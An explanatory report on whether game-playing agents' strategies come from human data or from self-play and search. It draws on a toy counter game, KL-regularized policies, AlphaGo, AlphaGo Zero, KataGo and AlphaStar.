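# Telling Whether an Agent's Strategies Come from Human Data or from Its Own Search

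## What does it mean for a strategy to come from human data or from search?

In machine learning, an agent is a program that chooses actions, such as moves in a board game, orders to units in a video game, or the next word of an answer. Many strong agents learn in two stages. First they copy people, from recorded games or written text. Then they practice, and training makes whatever scored well more likely. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned this way, and so do today's large language models. Such an agent learns some of its strategies from people and finds others itself, and the network contains no labels showing which are which.

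The difference matters in practice because people can recognize and prepare for a strategy that humans already use, whereas one that the agent found alone may surprise everybody. But the meaning of "came from human data" is unclear, so it helps to define it first for a game small enough to solve by hand.

### A game with ten counters

In a simple game, two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile of up to ten, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player who leaves a multiple of four can always win by answering each of the opponent's moves so that the two moves together remove four counters. So the winning move is to take two from a pile of ten, or one from a pile of nine. With eight counters, every move loses against a competent opponent.

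A policy gives the probability that an agent takes each action in each situation. Here it could be a table with a row for each of the ten pile sizes and a column for each of the three actions. Go has too many situations for a table, so a neural network computes the probabilities.

Suppose a café has kept records of many thousands of games between customers who never worked out the theory. Each record is a demonstration, a human game that an agent can learn from by copying. Customers usually leave four counters when they face five, six or seven, a trick most people spot. They always take one counter when they face eight. When they face ten, they take three, except that one time in 10,000 somebody takes two. Nobody has ever taken just one counter when facing nine.

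Imitation learning (also called supervised learning on human data) trains a policy to predict the actions in the demonstrations. The resulting policy handles ten counters as badly as the café's players do. Reinforcement learning needs no examples. The agent plays, receives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and training raises the probability of actions that did better than expected. In self-play, the opponent is the agent or a copy of it. Starting from random moves, such an agent would first learn to take the last counters, then to leave its opponent four, and then to leave eight.

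Tree search looks ahead through possible continuations before choosing a move. In a game with ten counters, a program can follow every line to the end. Go has too many lines for that, so the program uses a network's move probabilities to decide which ones to explore. When those probabilities come from demonstrations, they form a human prior. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues ran search and learning in a loop. The network guided the search, the search produced better move probabilities, and the network trained to match them, so the results of one round's search shaped the network's initial probabilities in the next.

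### Origin as a counterfactual

A workable definition is that a strategy comes from human data if the agent would lack it without that data. This follows David Lewis's 1973 theory, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), in which a cause makes a difference to what would have happened without it. Machine learning researchers use the same test. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) applies it to single training examples. *GUDA* (2026) applies it to groups of examples in image generators, comparing a model trained on everything with one trained without the group. For a game-playing agent, the comparison is with a from-scratch twin, an agent of the same design that never saw a demonstration.

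The test first has to account for chance. Training involves random starting weights and random ordering of data, so retraining on identical data can give a different model, as Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) stress in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. They compare whole distributions of training runs with and without the data. Lewis similarly adapted his account of causation to chance, requiring that the effect would have been much less likely without the cause. Data may even mainly affect how much the runs agree. In a toy regression, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a data point whose removal shifted the average prediction modestly but sharply increased the spread between runs.

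The answer also depends on how long the twin may train. In the counter game, the twin will find every strategy within a few minutes. In StarCraft, a new plan may need thousands of correct steps in a row, so random trial could run for a very long time without finding it. The same strategy can depend on human data with a training budget of one week but not with a budget of ten years, so every claim about a strategy's origin depends on a training budget, whether or not it is stated.

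With the test in place, two facts about a strategy sort it: how often people use it, and whether the twin finds it.

| Case | Definition | In the counter game |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | The agent would lack it without the human data | Always taking one from eight |
| Rediscovered | People use it, and the agent would find it without their data | Leaving four |
| Amplified | Rare in the human data or the imitating policy, made common by reinforcement learning | Taking two from ten |
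| Novel | Absent from the relevant human record, found by the agent | Taking one from nine |

Of the four, taking one from eight comes most purely from human data. Every move from eight loses to good play, so reward gives the agent no incentive to drop the café's habit and the twin no incentive to adopt it.

The cases can overlap. "Amplified" describes a change in frequency, so an amplified strategy can also be rediscovered. Taking two from ten is both, since the twin would find it easily. In so small a game, imitating the records makes this move harder to find, because a random policy tries it a third of the time and the imitating policy only once in 10,000. A strategy can also be both novel and inherited. Suppose training is short, and the agent works out the right move from nine only because it had already copied the trick of leaving four. No customer ever played the move, but the agent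 would not have found it without the customers' games.

Rediscovered strategies raise a harder problem, which philosophers call preemption. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, two assassins aim at a dictator, and the second holds back on seeing the first fire. The first assassin's shot caused the death, even though the second would have fired if the first had not. An agent that copied "leave four" from the café but would otherwise have learned it from self-play is in the same situation. Retraining without the records shows that the agent did not need them, but not where this particular network got the move. Lewis's remedy was to trace the chain of intermediate events, which for an agent means examining copies of the network saved during training. If the network already had the move before its first game of self-play, the agent copied it.

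A strategy can also depend on both human data and search. If demonstrations make a move just common enough for the agent to find it in practice, and reward then makes it dominant, removing either the demonstrations or the reward removes the strategy. There is then no good way to say what percentage of the strategy is human, because each cause would get full credit.

Resemblance to human play is also weak evidence that a strategy came from human data. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, added a short tree search to a chess network that imitates players rated around 1900. With search, the network's top choice matched the human move 54.3 percent of the time, up from 53.2 percent without it, probably because strong players look ahead too.

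### Human influence without human games

Demonstrations are the most obvious way for people to shape an agent, but there are others. In the counter game, a designer could penalize the agent for departing from café play, or reward it each time it leaves four counters. The designer could also script the ending ("if three or fewer remain, take them all"), restrict the available actions, start practice games from nine counters because that position puzzles people, or supply an opponent that imitates the customers. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes how DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, AlphaStar, combined most of these methods.

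An agent trained with "no human data" uses no demonstrations, and so nothing built from them, such as the penalty or the imitating opponent. Human knowledge can still reach the agent through the other channels. OpenAI Five learned the video game Dota 2 by self-play, but Berner, Brockman and colleagues report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that its designers wrote the reward from their own familiarity with the game and scripted the order in which its characters bought items.

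Human influence is easier to overlook when it comes through starting positions. The developers of KataGo, an open-source Go program, trained some versions with 5 to 10 percent of the starting or "hint" positions drawn from human and other outside material. *Experimental Neural Nets*, the release note, correctly adds that all the training data still came from self-play. For one hard Go problem, according to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, KataGo practiced from positions in earlier human attempts at a solution, without any information about which move people thought best. People chose the positions, but KataGo had to find the good moves itself. If it then found a new move in a position it would never have reached alone, the human positions would still be among that move's causes.

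The design of the learner can also contain human input. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) objected to the claim that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor trained without human games, started from a blank slate. Marcus treats a system's abilities as a function of four things: built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing the world, built-in knowledge, and experience. Dropping demonstrations changes only the experience. The programmers still supplied tree search, the rules, the board's grid and its symmetries, and Silver and colleagues list the last three themselves. Marcus is right that the slate was not blank, but his point matters less for the origin of a particular strategy. Rules and symmetries make some strategies easier to find but, unlike a bonus for leaving four, don't reward any particular one.

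### What a penalty for leaving human play does

The penalty deserves a closer look because its effect has an exact formula. Write h(a) for the human policy's probability of action a and π(a) for the new policy's. Write A(a) for the action's advantage, meaning how much better it does than the human policy does on average in that position. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

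KL(π, h) = Σ π(a) log [π(a) / h(a)]

It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π favors actions that people rarely take. Training seeks the π that maximizes

Σ π(a) A(a) − β KL(π, h)

where β sets the price of departing from people. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another must gain nothing, so A(a) − β log [π(a) / h(a)] has to be the same for every action with positive probability. Rearranging gives

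π(a) ∝ h(a) × exp(A(a) / β)

The new policy is a reweighted version of the human policy. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) proves this for a single reward, and *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) derives the version with advantages.

With ten counters, café players take three with probability 0.9999 and two with probability 0.0001. For the agent to choose the two moves equally often, the exponential must offset a factor of about 10,000. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.2, so taking two needs an advantage of about 9.2β over taking three. If good play follows, taking two wins and taking three loses, which is a gap of 2. With β at 0.5, the agent still takes two only about 0.5 percent of the time. With β at 0.1, it takes two 99.998 percent of the time. The two moves are equally likely when β is about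 0.22.

Taking one from nine has human probability zero, so multiplying that probability by a factor for the move's advantage still gives zero, however large the advantage. Neural networks seldom give a legal move a probability of exactly zero, but a move at one in a billion needs an advantage of 20.7β to offset that probability, and an agent that learns from its own games may never play it. An agent can more easily arrive at a new long plan, because it can combine common moves into a sequence that nobody has played. For example, a sequence of twenty moves, each of which people would choose half the time, has a probability of about one in a million.

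Jacob and colleagues measured the effect of β in Diplomacy, a seven-player game of alliances, here played without conversation. With a fairly strong penalty, the agent predicted human orders as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as high against imitators. With a penalty a hundred times weaker, it played better but matched people less closely, though still more closely than search with no penalty.

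These results change if the KL penalty is reversed to KL(h, π). The reversed penalty discourages the agent from abandoning moves that people make, and Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, point out that it stays finite when the agent plays moves that the reference policy never plays. The solution becomes π(a) = β h(a) / (α − A(a)), with α chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. The rare move in the earlier example now becomes as likely as the common move at an advantage of about 2β instead of 9.2β. The agent can also play the earlier example's unseen move: with β at 0.1, maximizing the same objective gives it a probability of 95 percent. Knowing only that an agent was trained with a KL penalty is therefore not enough to tell whether it could have adopted moves that people never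 play.

Tree search with a human prior behaves somewhat like this second version. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that the search in AlphaGo's family of programs approximately solves the KL(h, π) problem, with a β that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of simulated continuations. The prior fades as the search gets longer, but it can hide a move for a while. At each step these programs examine the move with the highest value of

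estimated value + c × prior × √N / (1 + n)

where c is a constant, N counts all simulations so far and n counts those that began with the move in question. If taking two and taking three look equally good at first, taking two gets its first look only after about 10,000 simulations. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 per move in its training games, and its designers mixed random noise into the prior so that every move had some chance of a look.

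### Kinds of evidence

Researchers can use five kinds of evidence. An agent's outputs show how closely its play resembles the human record, but copying and rediscovery explain a resemblance equally well. Retraining without the human data directly tests whether the strategy would still appear, but requires at least one more training run and preferably several. Copies of the network saved during training show whether a strategy was present before self-play began. Internal states can reveal what the network represents at each stage, usually through a probe, a small model trained to read a chosen quantity from the network's activations. Data attribution ranks training examples by estimating how much each one caused a behavior, though *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) warns that in reinforcement learning each record also changes which records the agent collects next.

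## What did Go programs take from human games, and what did they find themselves?

Go is the natural first case because DeepMind built champion-beating programs both with and without human games. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player has about 250 legal moves to choose from each turn, and a game lasts about 150 moves.

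### How AlphaGo combined human games with self-play

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe the first version of AlphaGo, which beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. They trained its parts in this order:

1. A policy network learned to predict human moves from 160,000 games by strong players on the KGS Go Server. On positions outside its training data, its top choice matched the player's move 57 percent of the time.
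2. A much simpler "rollout" policy also learned from human games. It matched only 24 percent of moves, but it needed 2 microseconds per move instead of 3 milliseconds, so it could quickly play a game out to the end.
3. A copy of the policy network practiced for a day against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. It then beat the original in more than 80 percent of games.
4. A value network learned to predict the winner from a position, using 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play.

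The value network needed self-play because it memorized the human games. After training on KGS games, its error was 0.19 on those games but 0.37 on new ones. With self-play games, the two errors were almost equal, at about 0.23. But the positions it learned from were still mostly ones that human-like play leads to, because the human-trained policy played each game up to a random point. After one random move, the policy from step 3 played both sides to the end, which gave the result. For the match against Lee Sedol, DeepMind instead trained the value network on fast games that the whole program played against itself, and repeated the cycle several times.

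During a match, a tree search joined the parts. Each simulation started from the current position and followed, at every step, the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

This is the search rule from the counter game. In AlphaGo, Q is the average score of the positions that simulations reached after the move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P is the move's probability under the human-trained policy network. As before, N is the number of simulations and n is the number that chose the move. The constant c was 5 in the match against Fan Hui. When a simulation reached a new position, the value network scored it, the rollout policy played it to the end, and the program averaged the two results. After the simulations ended, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often.

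A move that people almost never play can still be chosen under this rule. In a simplified example, an even position has only two candidate moves, with priors of 0.5 and 0.0001, and both start at Q = 0. The search tries the common move first. After N simulations, the common move's bonus has shrunk to about 2.5/√N, while the untried move's bonus has grown to 0.0005√N. The bonuses are equal at about 5,000 simulations, when the rare move gets its first try. If it turns out to be worth 0.1 more than the common move, which means a chance of winning 5 percentage points higher, the search gives it every following simulation, and it becomes the most-tried move after about 10,000 in total. If the common move's Q has already reached 0.1 while the untried move's Q is still 0, the rare move gets its first try only after about 50,000 simulations.

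AlphaGo had enough computing power to wait that long. Each processor thread ran about 1,000 rollouts a second, and the version that played Fan Hui had 1,202 processors. The real program also adjusted the prior with a "temperature" of 0.67. If this is a temperature in the usual sense, a prior of 0.0001 would shrink to about 0.000001. If 0.67 is instead an exponent, as the paper's notation suggests, the prior would grow to about 0.002.

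AlphaGo used a policy trained on human games to decide which moves its search examined first, and relied on self-play for much of its evaluation of positions. When Silver and colleagues (2016) replaced that policy in the search with the stronger one trained further by self-play, the program played worse. They suggest that people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. For evaluating positions, however, a value network built from the stronger policy worked better than one built from the human-trained policy.

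AlphaGo's developers removed parts from the finished program and measured its strength in Elo points, where a 230-point lead means winning about 79 percent of games. Removing the value network lowered its rating by about 470 points. Replacing the human-trained policy network with a simpler pattern-based predictor lowered it by about 810. AlphaGo clearly relied on its human prior, but these tests changed a finished program without retraining it, so they don't show whether self-play could have supplied an equally good prior.

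### Where did move 37 come from?

In the second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's move 37 surprised the professional commentators, one of whom at first took it for an input error. The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone. Players know the shape well, but this one was farther from the edge than usual. Google reported after the match that there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move, a figure that presumably came from the human-trained policy network.

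So imitation alone would almost never have chosen the move, but a human might still have found it. Google gave the same odds, 1 in 10,000, for Lee's own move 78 in the fourth game, which led to AlphaGo's only loss. A policy network without search predicts what players do at first sight, and Lee could think for much longer.

Human players regularly make moves that were individually very improbable. If every position has 100 legal moves with a probability of 0.0001 each, a human will play one of them about once every 100 moves, or once or twice a game. Most of those will be mistakes. Move 37 is interesting because it was both improbable and good, and the prior measures only how probable a move is.

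AlphaGo must have found that the move was good through something other than imitation, either the value network, which learned from self-play before the match, or the lookahead during the game. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017) argues that it was the value network. The move's prior was so low that it needed a high Q to be chosen. Part of Q came from rollouts, but the rollout policy had learned from human games, so the paper concludes that the high Q must have come from the value network.

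The last step is mistaken. A rollout ends in an actual win or loss, so rollouts using a policy that would never choose move 37 can still show that games tend to go well after it. Q also averages over positions many moves later, so lookahead could have raised Q even if the value network had given the move a low score at first.

DeepMind had a way to tell whether move 37 came from self-play training or from lookahead. For one position from an informal game against Fan Hui, Silver and colleagues showed the value network's immediate score for each move, the scores after search with the value network alone and with rollouts alone, and the human-trained policy's probabilities. In the same display for move 37, a high immediate score would point to self-play training, while a score that rose only as the search went deeper would point to lookahead.

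A network can learn to play a move like move 37 without search. A recent KataGo network gives that move a probability of about 25 percent before any search, though KataGo had far more training than AlphaGo, so we can't infer from this what happened in 2016. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* points out that chance also matters, because a second AlphaGo trained on the same human games might never have explored moves of this kind in self-play, and so might never have learned their value.

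### AlphaGo Zero as a from-scratch twin

AlphaGo Zero, which trained without human games, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. Silver and colleagues report that it overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, after 36 hours and beat it 100–0 in a match after 72 hours. A larger version, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had started from human data and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

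These results show that a program can reach superhuman strength in Go without human games. They do not measure how much the human games contributed to AlphaGo, because the programs also differed in other ways. AlphaGo Zero had a newer type of network, and it used one network for both policy and value, while AlphaGo Lee used two. When the researchers trained all the designs on the same self-play games, each of these changes added roughly 600 Elo points.

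AlphaGo Master is a closer match to AlphaGo Zero, with the same network design, learning method and search method. But it started from human data, and it also used rollouts and input features that people had designed by hand. The 40-day AlphaGo Zero rated 327 points higher, and nobody can tell from this comparison how much of the gap came from the human games. A cleaner experiment would change only the starting weights and train several copies of each program.

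Even then, match scores would measure strength, not strategy. More useful here is the record of what AlphaGo Zero played during training. Silver and colleagues followed joseki, standard sequences of moves in a corner that professionals have worked out over generations. They picked five that are common in professional games, and all five appeared in AlphaGo Zero's self-play within the three days. They also recorded which corner sequence was the most frequent at different stages:

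| Training time | What AlphaGo Zero played |
|---|---|
| 3 hours | Greedy attempts to capture stones, like a human beginner |
| 10 hours | Favorite corner sequence begins with a weak move |
| 19 hours | Basic understanding of territory, influence and which groups of stones can survive |
| 47 hours | Favorite corner sequence is a "3-3 invasion" that professionals also play |
| Later | Prefers a new variation that professionals did not know |
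| 70 hours | Balanced games with several fights at once |

By this report's definitions, the five joseki are rediscovered strategies and the new variation is a novel one. However, the joseki's appearance in training games doesn't show that AlphaGo Zero preferred them. For the first 30 moves of each game, it chose moves at random in proportion to how often its search had tried them, so a sequence could appear without being preferred. None of the five ever had a frequency much above 0.4 percent. The 3-3 invasion is a better example of rediscovery, since AlphaGo Zero came to prefer it over every other corner sequence.

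It also shows why a claim about a strategy's origin should specify the amount of training. A researcher who stopped the run at 47 hours would have concluded that self-play leads to the professionals' sequence, but a day later the same run was producing a different one. Strategies that a twin drops are useful evidence about inheritance. If Master kept playing the old sequence while AlphaGo Zero abandoned it, Master's human games would be the likely reason.

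AlphaGo Zero was surprisingly late to understand ladders, which human beginners learn among their first lessons. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones in a zigzag that can cross the whole board, and a stone far away can decide whether the capture works. AlphaGo Zero probably learned ladders late because a ladder works only if every step is correct, so a learner gains nothing from getting most of it right, whereas a teacher can explain the whole pattern to a person in a minute.

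The 2016 AlphaGo did not have this difficulty because its designers gave the network an input marking each point where a ladder would succeed. Its skill with ladders therefore came from its designers rather than from human games. If researchers had removed only the human games from its training, the program would have kept this skill, and they could have mistaken it for the program's own discovery.

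### How often do the networks match professional moves?

Resemblance to human play is good evidence of inheritance only if a network trained on human games matches human moves far more often than one that never saw any. Silver and colleagues trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design on human games from KGS and compared it with the self-taught networks on a separate collection of professional games. For each position, they checked whether the network's most probable move was the one the professional played. They also measured each network's error in predicting the winner, where a perfect prediction scores zero and always answering "50 percent" scores 0.25.

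| Network | Learned from | Professional moves matched | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 3 days | Human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Smaller, 3 days | Self-play | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Larger, 40 days | Self-play | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The self-taught networks chose the same move as professionals about half the time, while a random choice among 250 legal moves would match 0.4 percent of the time. Training on human games added only 3 to 5 percentage points. The larger self-taught network was also closer to professional play than the smaller one, although neither had human data. Good players, whether human or program, often choose the same moves because those moves are good.

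This makes a single match almost worthless as evidence. Suppose a network is equally likely to be the human-trained one or a self-taught one. If its top choice in some position matches the professional's move, the chance that it is the human-trained one rises from 50 percent to between 51 and 53 percent.

Many positions together give stronger evidence. With about 1,100 independent positions, a 3-point difference would be two standard errors, enough to tell these particular networks apart. But differences between human-trained networks and between sets of test games can shift the match rate just as much. On KGS games, an older and smaller human-trained network matched 55.9 percent of moves and the newer one 60.4 percent. The newer one matched only 54.3 percent on professional games, because it had learned from amateurs. A network of unknown history that matches 51 percent of professional moves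 could be a strong self-taught network or a weaker human-trained one.

Playing strength also doesn't show whether a program's strategies came from human games. Among the human-trained networks of 2016, small gains in predicting human moves went with large gains in strength. AlphaGo Zero, however, predicted human moves less well than the human-trained network but beat the player built on that network within the first 24 hours of training.

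The last column of the table shows that matching the moves in human games and judging who will win them are different skills. The self-taught networks predicted the winners of professional games better than the networks trained on human games did. The paper's main text mistakenly reverses this result. The comparison is not quite even, because the researchers gave winner prediction only a hundredth of its usual weight when training on human games, to prevent memorization. Still, a network trained without any human games evaluated human positions well.

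A sharper test would use only positions where the human-trained and self-taught networks choose different moves. If an unknown agent keeps choosing the human-trained network's moves in those positions, general skill is a less convincing explanation for the match. The best positions would be those where the human move is slightly worse, because self-play gives an agent no reason to learn it.

### A better measure of human play

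"Human play" in these tests is an average over many kinds of player. KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes a July 2024 model that separates them. It learned from many human games to predict the moves of players at different ranks and in different periods. For professional games, a user can choose the year.

The KataGo release notes show which moves its network predicts for players of different ranks in the same position. For a 20-kyu player, who is close to a beginner, it predicts a simple reply next to the opponent's last stone. For a 1-dan amateur, it favors moves that make good local shape. For a 9-dan player, its top prediction is a strike at a specific weak point, which analysis confirmed is among the best moves.

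This helps explain why professional games are a poor test of whether an agent's moves came from human data. An agent that plays the same move as a 9-dan professional may have copied it or found it through its own search, because the move is good. The habits of 1-dan amateurs, including their mistakes, are harder to explain without human data when they appear in an agent's play.

The release notes compare the network's output to a top player's "first instinct with no reading", where "reading" is the Go term for looking ahead. At high ranks, the network therefore predicts less accurately what players do after long thought. A very low probability from such a network, including the one for move 37, can mean that people would never play the move, or only that they need time to find it.

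### Why human games after 2016 are a poor baseline

To tell whether a program's strategy is novel, researchers need a record of human games that programs haven't influenced. In Go, that record ends soon after AlphaGo's victory in 2016. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, studied 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021. They used KataGo to estimate how much each move lowered the player's chance of winning compared with the best move available. The quality of play barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's win and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017.

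They also measured novelty by finding, for each game, the first move that made the sequence so far different from every earlier game in the database. As a database grows, that move should come later and later, and until 2016 it did. Then professionals began to leave known sequences earlier. Their novel moves also improved, from an average of about 0.6 percentage points worse than other moves to only about 0.1 points worse.

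The study has no comparison group of professionals without access to programs, so it cannot prove that programs caused the change. KataGo also did the scoring, so players who adopted the moves it rates highly would score better almost automatically. But an abrupt change after 66 flat years, just when the programs arrived, is hard to explain in any other way.

Suppose a program discovers an opening in 2017 and professionals adopt it. This could cause two kinds of error in research on where an agent's strategies come from. First, an agent trained on human games from 2020 may copy the opening. Retraining it without those games would correctly show that the opening came from human data, but not that people had learned it from a program. Second, an agent trained without human games may find the same opening, which would look already known when compared with games from 2020 but novel when compared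 with games from 2015.

The results of Shin and colleagues suggest that deleting every move that matches a program's choice would not rid later human games of the programs' influence, because professionals seem to have absorbed general ideas from the programs too. About 40 percent of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's first choice, but the other 60 percent also improved after 2016. So did play between moves 21 and 50, where nearly every game has diverged from all earlier ones and players cannot rely on memorized sequences. The researchers then added 600,000 simulated program moves to the record just before the programs' arrival, so that copies of those moves would no longer count as new, and the rise in novelty hardly changed.

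The safer baseline uses only games played before March 2016. KataGo's human-imitating network is a convenient approximation because it can predict professional play for a chosen year. But it learned from all the years together, so later games may still influence its predictions for 2015. A network trained only on the older games would avoid this.

By move 21, 99 percent of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, so under this measure of novelty move 37 was certain to be new, as were most of Lee Sedol's replies. To call a strategy novel in any interesting sense, a researcher has to compare patterns, such as a shoulder hit at an unusual distance from the edge, and the answer will depend on how broadly the researcher defines the pattern.

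### Did KataGo's self-play start from human games?

KataGo is the obvious choice today for a counterpart trained from scratch, because its networks and training games are public, but whether it qualifies depends on the version. KataGo's training history describes a run of 157 training days between December 2019 and June 2020. The first 117 days used no outside data, though the developers supplied input features and extra training targets specific to Go. In the last 40 days, they began to experiment with outside data.

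The starting and "hint" positions in the experiments described earlier give the program different amounts of help. A starting position only puts the program in a situation it might not have reached. A hint also singles out a possibly good but unexpected move, and *Experimental Neural Nets* explains that the search is then guaranteed to explore that move more deeply. The program still evaluates the move, but it no longer has to find it. If a hint came from a human game, the resulting strategy depends on human data in much the same way as one that starts from a human prior.

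One aim was to teach KataGo the flying dagger, an extremely complicated joseki associated with the professional Mi Yuting. The outside data did not make KataGo stronger overall. Its largest network rated 1,687 Elo points on day 117 and 1,690 on day 145, and the developers attribute the large gains after that to a change in the learning rate. A comparison of playing strength would therefore not have revealed the human influence. The developers published networks from many points in this period, so a researcher can check when KataGo's evaluation of a position changed and whether the change followed new outside data.

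KataGo's training on a single hard Go problem shows how much of earlier human solutions a starting position can reveal to a program. In 2019, KataGo trained for a week on a problem from a Japanese collection of 1713. Jane Street reports that about 70 percent of the practice games started from the problem. Of these, roughly five in six began partway through a line of play, mostly from earlier human solutions. KataGo rediscovered the "guzumi", one of the strangest moves people had found, only in the last few days of training. It also found three new moves in the main line, which changed the expected result from a 3-point win for Black to a win of 1 or 2 points for White.

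Some of the human lines contained the guzumi, so some practice games would have begun with it on the board. KataGo could learn from those games that the resulting positions were good, and a search from one move earlier could then find the guzumi easily. The three new moves are better evidence of independent discovery, although Jane Street leaves open whether KataGo would have explored enough if every game had started from the original problem.

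The current public run began in November 2020 from the final networks of the 2020 run and, according to KataGo's documentation, has continued to use outside data in limited ways. By autumn 2026, volunteers had contributed more than 106 million training games to it. Its networks are much stronger than the older ones, but their training included outside positions. The networks released with version 1.4.0 in 2020 are the better choice for a twin without human games, because they are the last and strongest that KataGo's developers trained before introducing outside data.

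## How much of AlphaStar's StarCraft play came from human replays?

AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the video game StarCraft II, learned first from human games and then by reinforcement learning. In 2019 it outranked 99.8 percent of active players. In a smaller experiment, a version trained without human data scored below the game's built-in "Very Easy" computer opponent. This is nearly the opposite of what happened in Go, where a program trained without human games overtook the programs that had learned from them.

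StarCraft II is a war game in which two players act at the same time. Each starts with a base and a few workers, who gather resources to pay for buildings, research and fighting units. A player loses when none of their buildings are left. Each player chooses one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units. Players see only the parts of the map near their own forces.

### Why is StarCraft hard to learn from scratch?

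According to Vinyals and colleagues, AlphaStar has about 10^26 possible actions at each step. A game takes thousands of actions, and the basic reward comes only at the end: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

Besides the size of the game, another difficulty is that a better strategy can lose more games until the agent learns to carry it out. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. Air units might work better, but the agent would have to construct the right buildings, produce the units and control them well, over thousands of steps. An agent that builds air units and uses them clumsily will lose more often than before, so reinforcement learning trains it to stop building them.

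*AlphaStar* (Choi, 2020), a thesis by one of the agent's developers, describes the same problem with the Banshee, an aircraft that can turn invisible. To raid an opponent with Banshees, a player has to check the opponent's defenses, put up several buildings, produce the aircraft, research invisibility, and then switch it on and off at the right moments. Leaving out any step is worse than not trying, so an agent has to find the whole plan at once. In the game with ten counters, by contrast, leaving four brings an immediate benefit, and an agent that has learned to do so can easily learn to leave eight.

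Imitation helps because human players' decisions are correlated. For example, players who put up the building for air units usually go on to produce them. Suppose a plan needs ten decisions in a row, and an agent exploring at random makes each of them one time in a hundred. It will carry out the whole plan once in 10^20 games on average. If one human player in 50 uses the plan, a good imitator will carry it out about once in 50 games, which gives reinforcement learning complete attempts to reward.

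### How AlphaStar used human replays

AlphaStar first learned to imitate players in the top 22 percent from 971,000 replays, which are complete recordings of games. Its developers then tuned it on 16,000 games won by much stronger players. The resulting agent, AlphaStar Supervised, outranked 84 percent of human players before any reinforcement learning.

Every agent in the reinforcement learning stage started as a copy of this imitating policy, and a KL penalty discouraged it from moving away from that policy. Vinyals and colleagues describe the penalty only as the KL divergence "between the supervised and current policy", without specifying its direction. The direction matters because one makes it almost impossible for an agent to adopt actions that people never take, while the other allows it.

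The replays also supplied goals. From each replay, the developers extracted a summary they called z, which listed the first 20 buildings and units the player made, and which units, buildings and upgrades appeared during the game. During training, the main agents often received a z from a randomly chosen human game, along with rewards for following it. One reward depended on how many changes it would take to turn the agent's build order into the human's. Each type of reward was active a quarter of the time.

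These rewards address the air-unit problem. If z comes from a game with early air units, the agent gets some reward for building them even when it loses, so it can keep practicing until it uses them well. AlphaStar also trained without z, and it didn't use z in its ranked matches against people.

Some of AlphaStar's training opponents also restarted repeatedly from human play. AlphaStar trained in a "league" that grew to almost 900 players, most of them saved copies of earlier agents. Besides the main agents, the league contained exploiters, which were trained to find strategies that beat the others. Main exploiters trained against the main agents and were reset to the policy trained to imitate human replays each time a copy of them joined the league. League exploiters looked for weaknesses in the whole league and had a 25 percent chance of being reset each time. The main agents were never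 reset. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) calculated in *TStarBot-X* that a main exploiter restarted about once a day, so over 44 days the three main exploiters together would have restarted from human play more than 100 times.

Finally, the replays influenced the network's design, because the developers chose and tuned its components based on how well they worked for imitation. An otherwise identical agent trained from scratch with the same network would therefore still benefit slightly from human data.

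### What happened when DeepMind removed the human data?

Vinyals and colleagues tested most of these ingredients in an ablation. They used one map, only Protoss-against-Protoss games, and only main agents, which played half their games against themselves and half against past players. They trained the agents for 10^10 steps and measured Elo relative to a bot that never acts.

| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
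| Bot that never acts | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Built-in Very Easy bot | 418 |
| Built-in Elite bot | 603 |
| Imitation alone | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitating policy | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the KL penalty and z | 1,540 |

AlphaStar's strength depended on human data under these conditions, and starting from weights trained on human replays was not enough to produce it. Reinforcement learning improved on imitation by only 84 points when the replays supplied just the initial weights, compared with 604 points when the penalty and z were also used.

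DeepMind's October 2019 post *AlphaStar* suggests why. An agent left to itself concentrates on the strategies that are easier to improve. It abandons the harder ones before learning to use them properly, which makes them look even worse. The penalty and z kept the harder strategies in use for longer.

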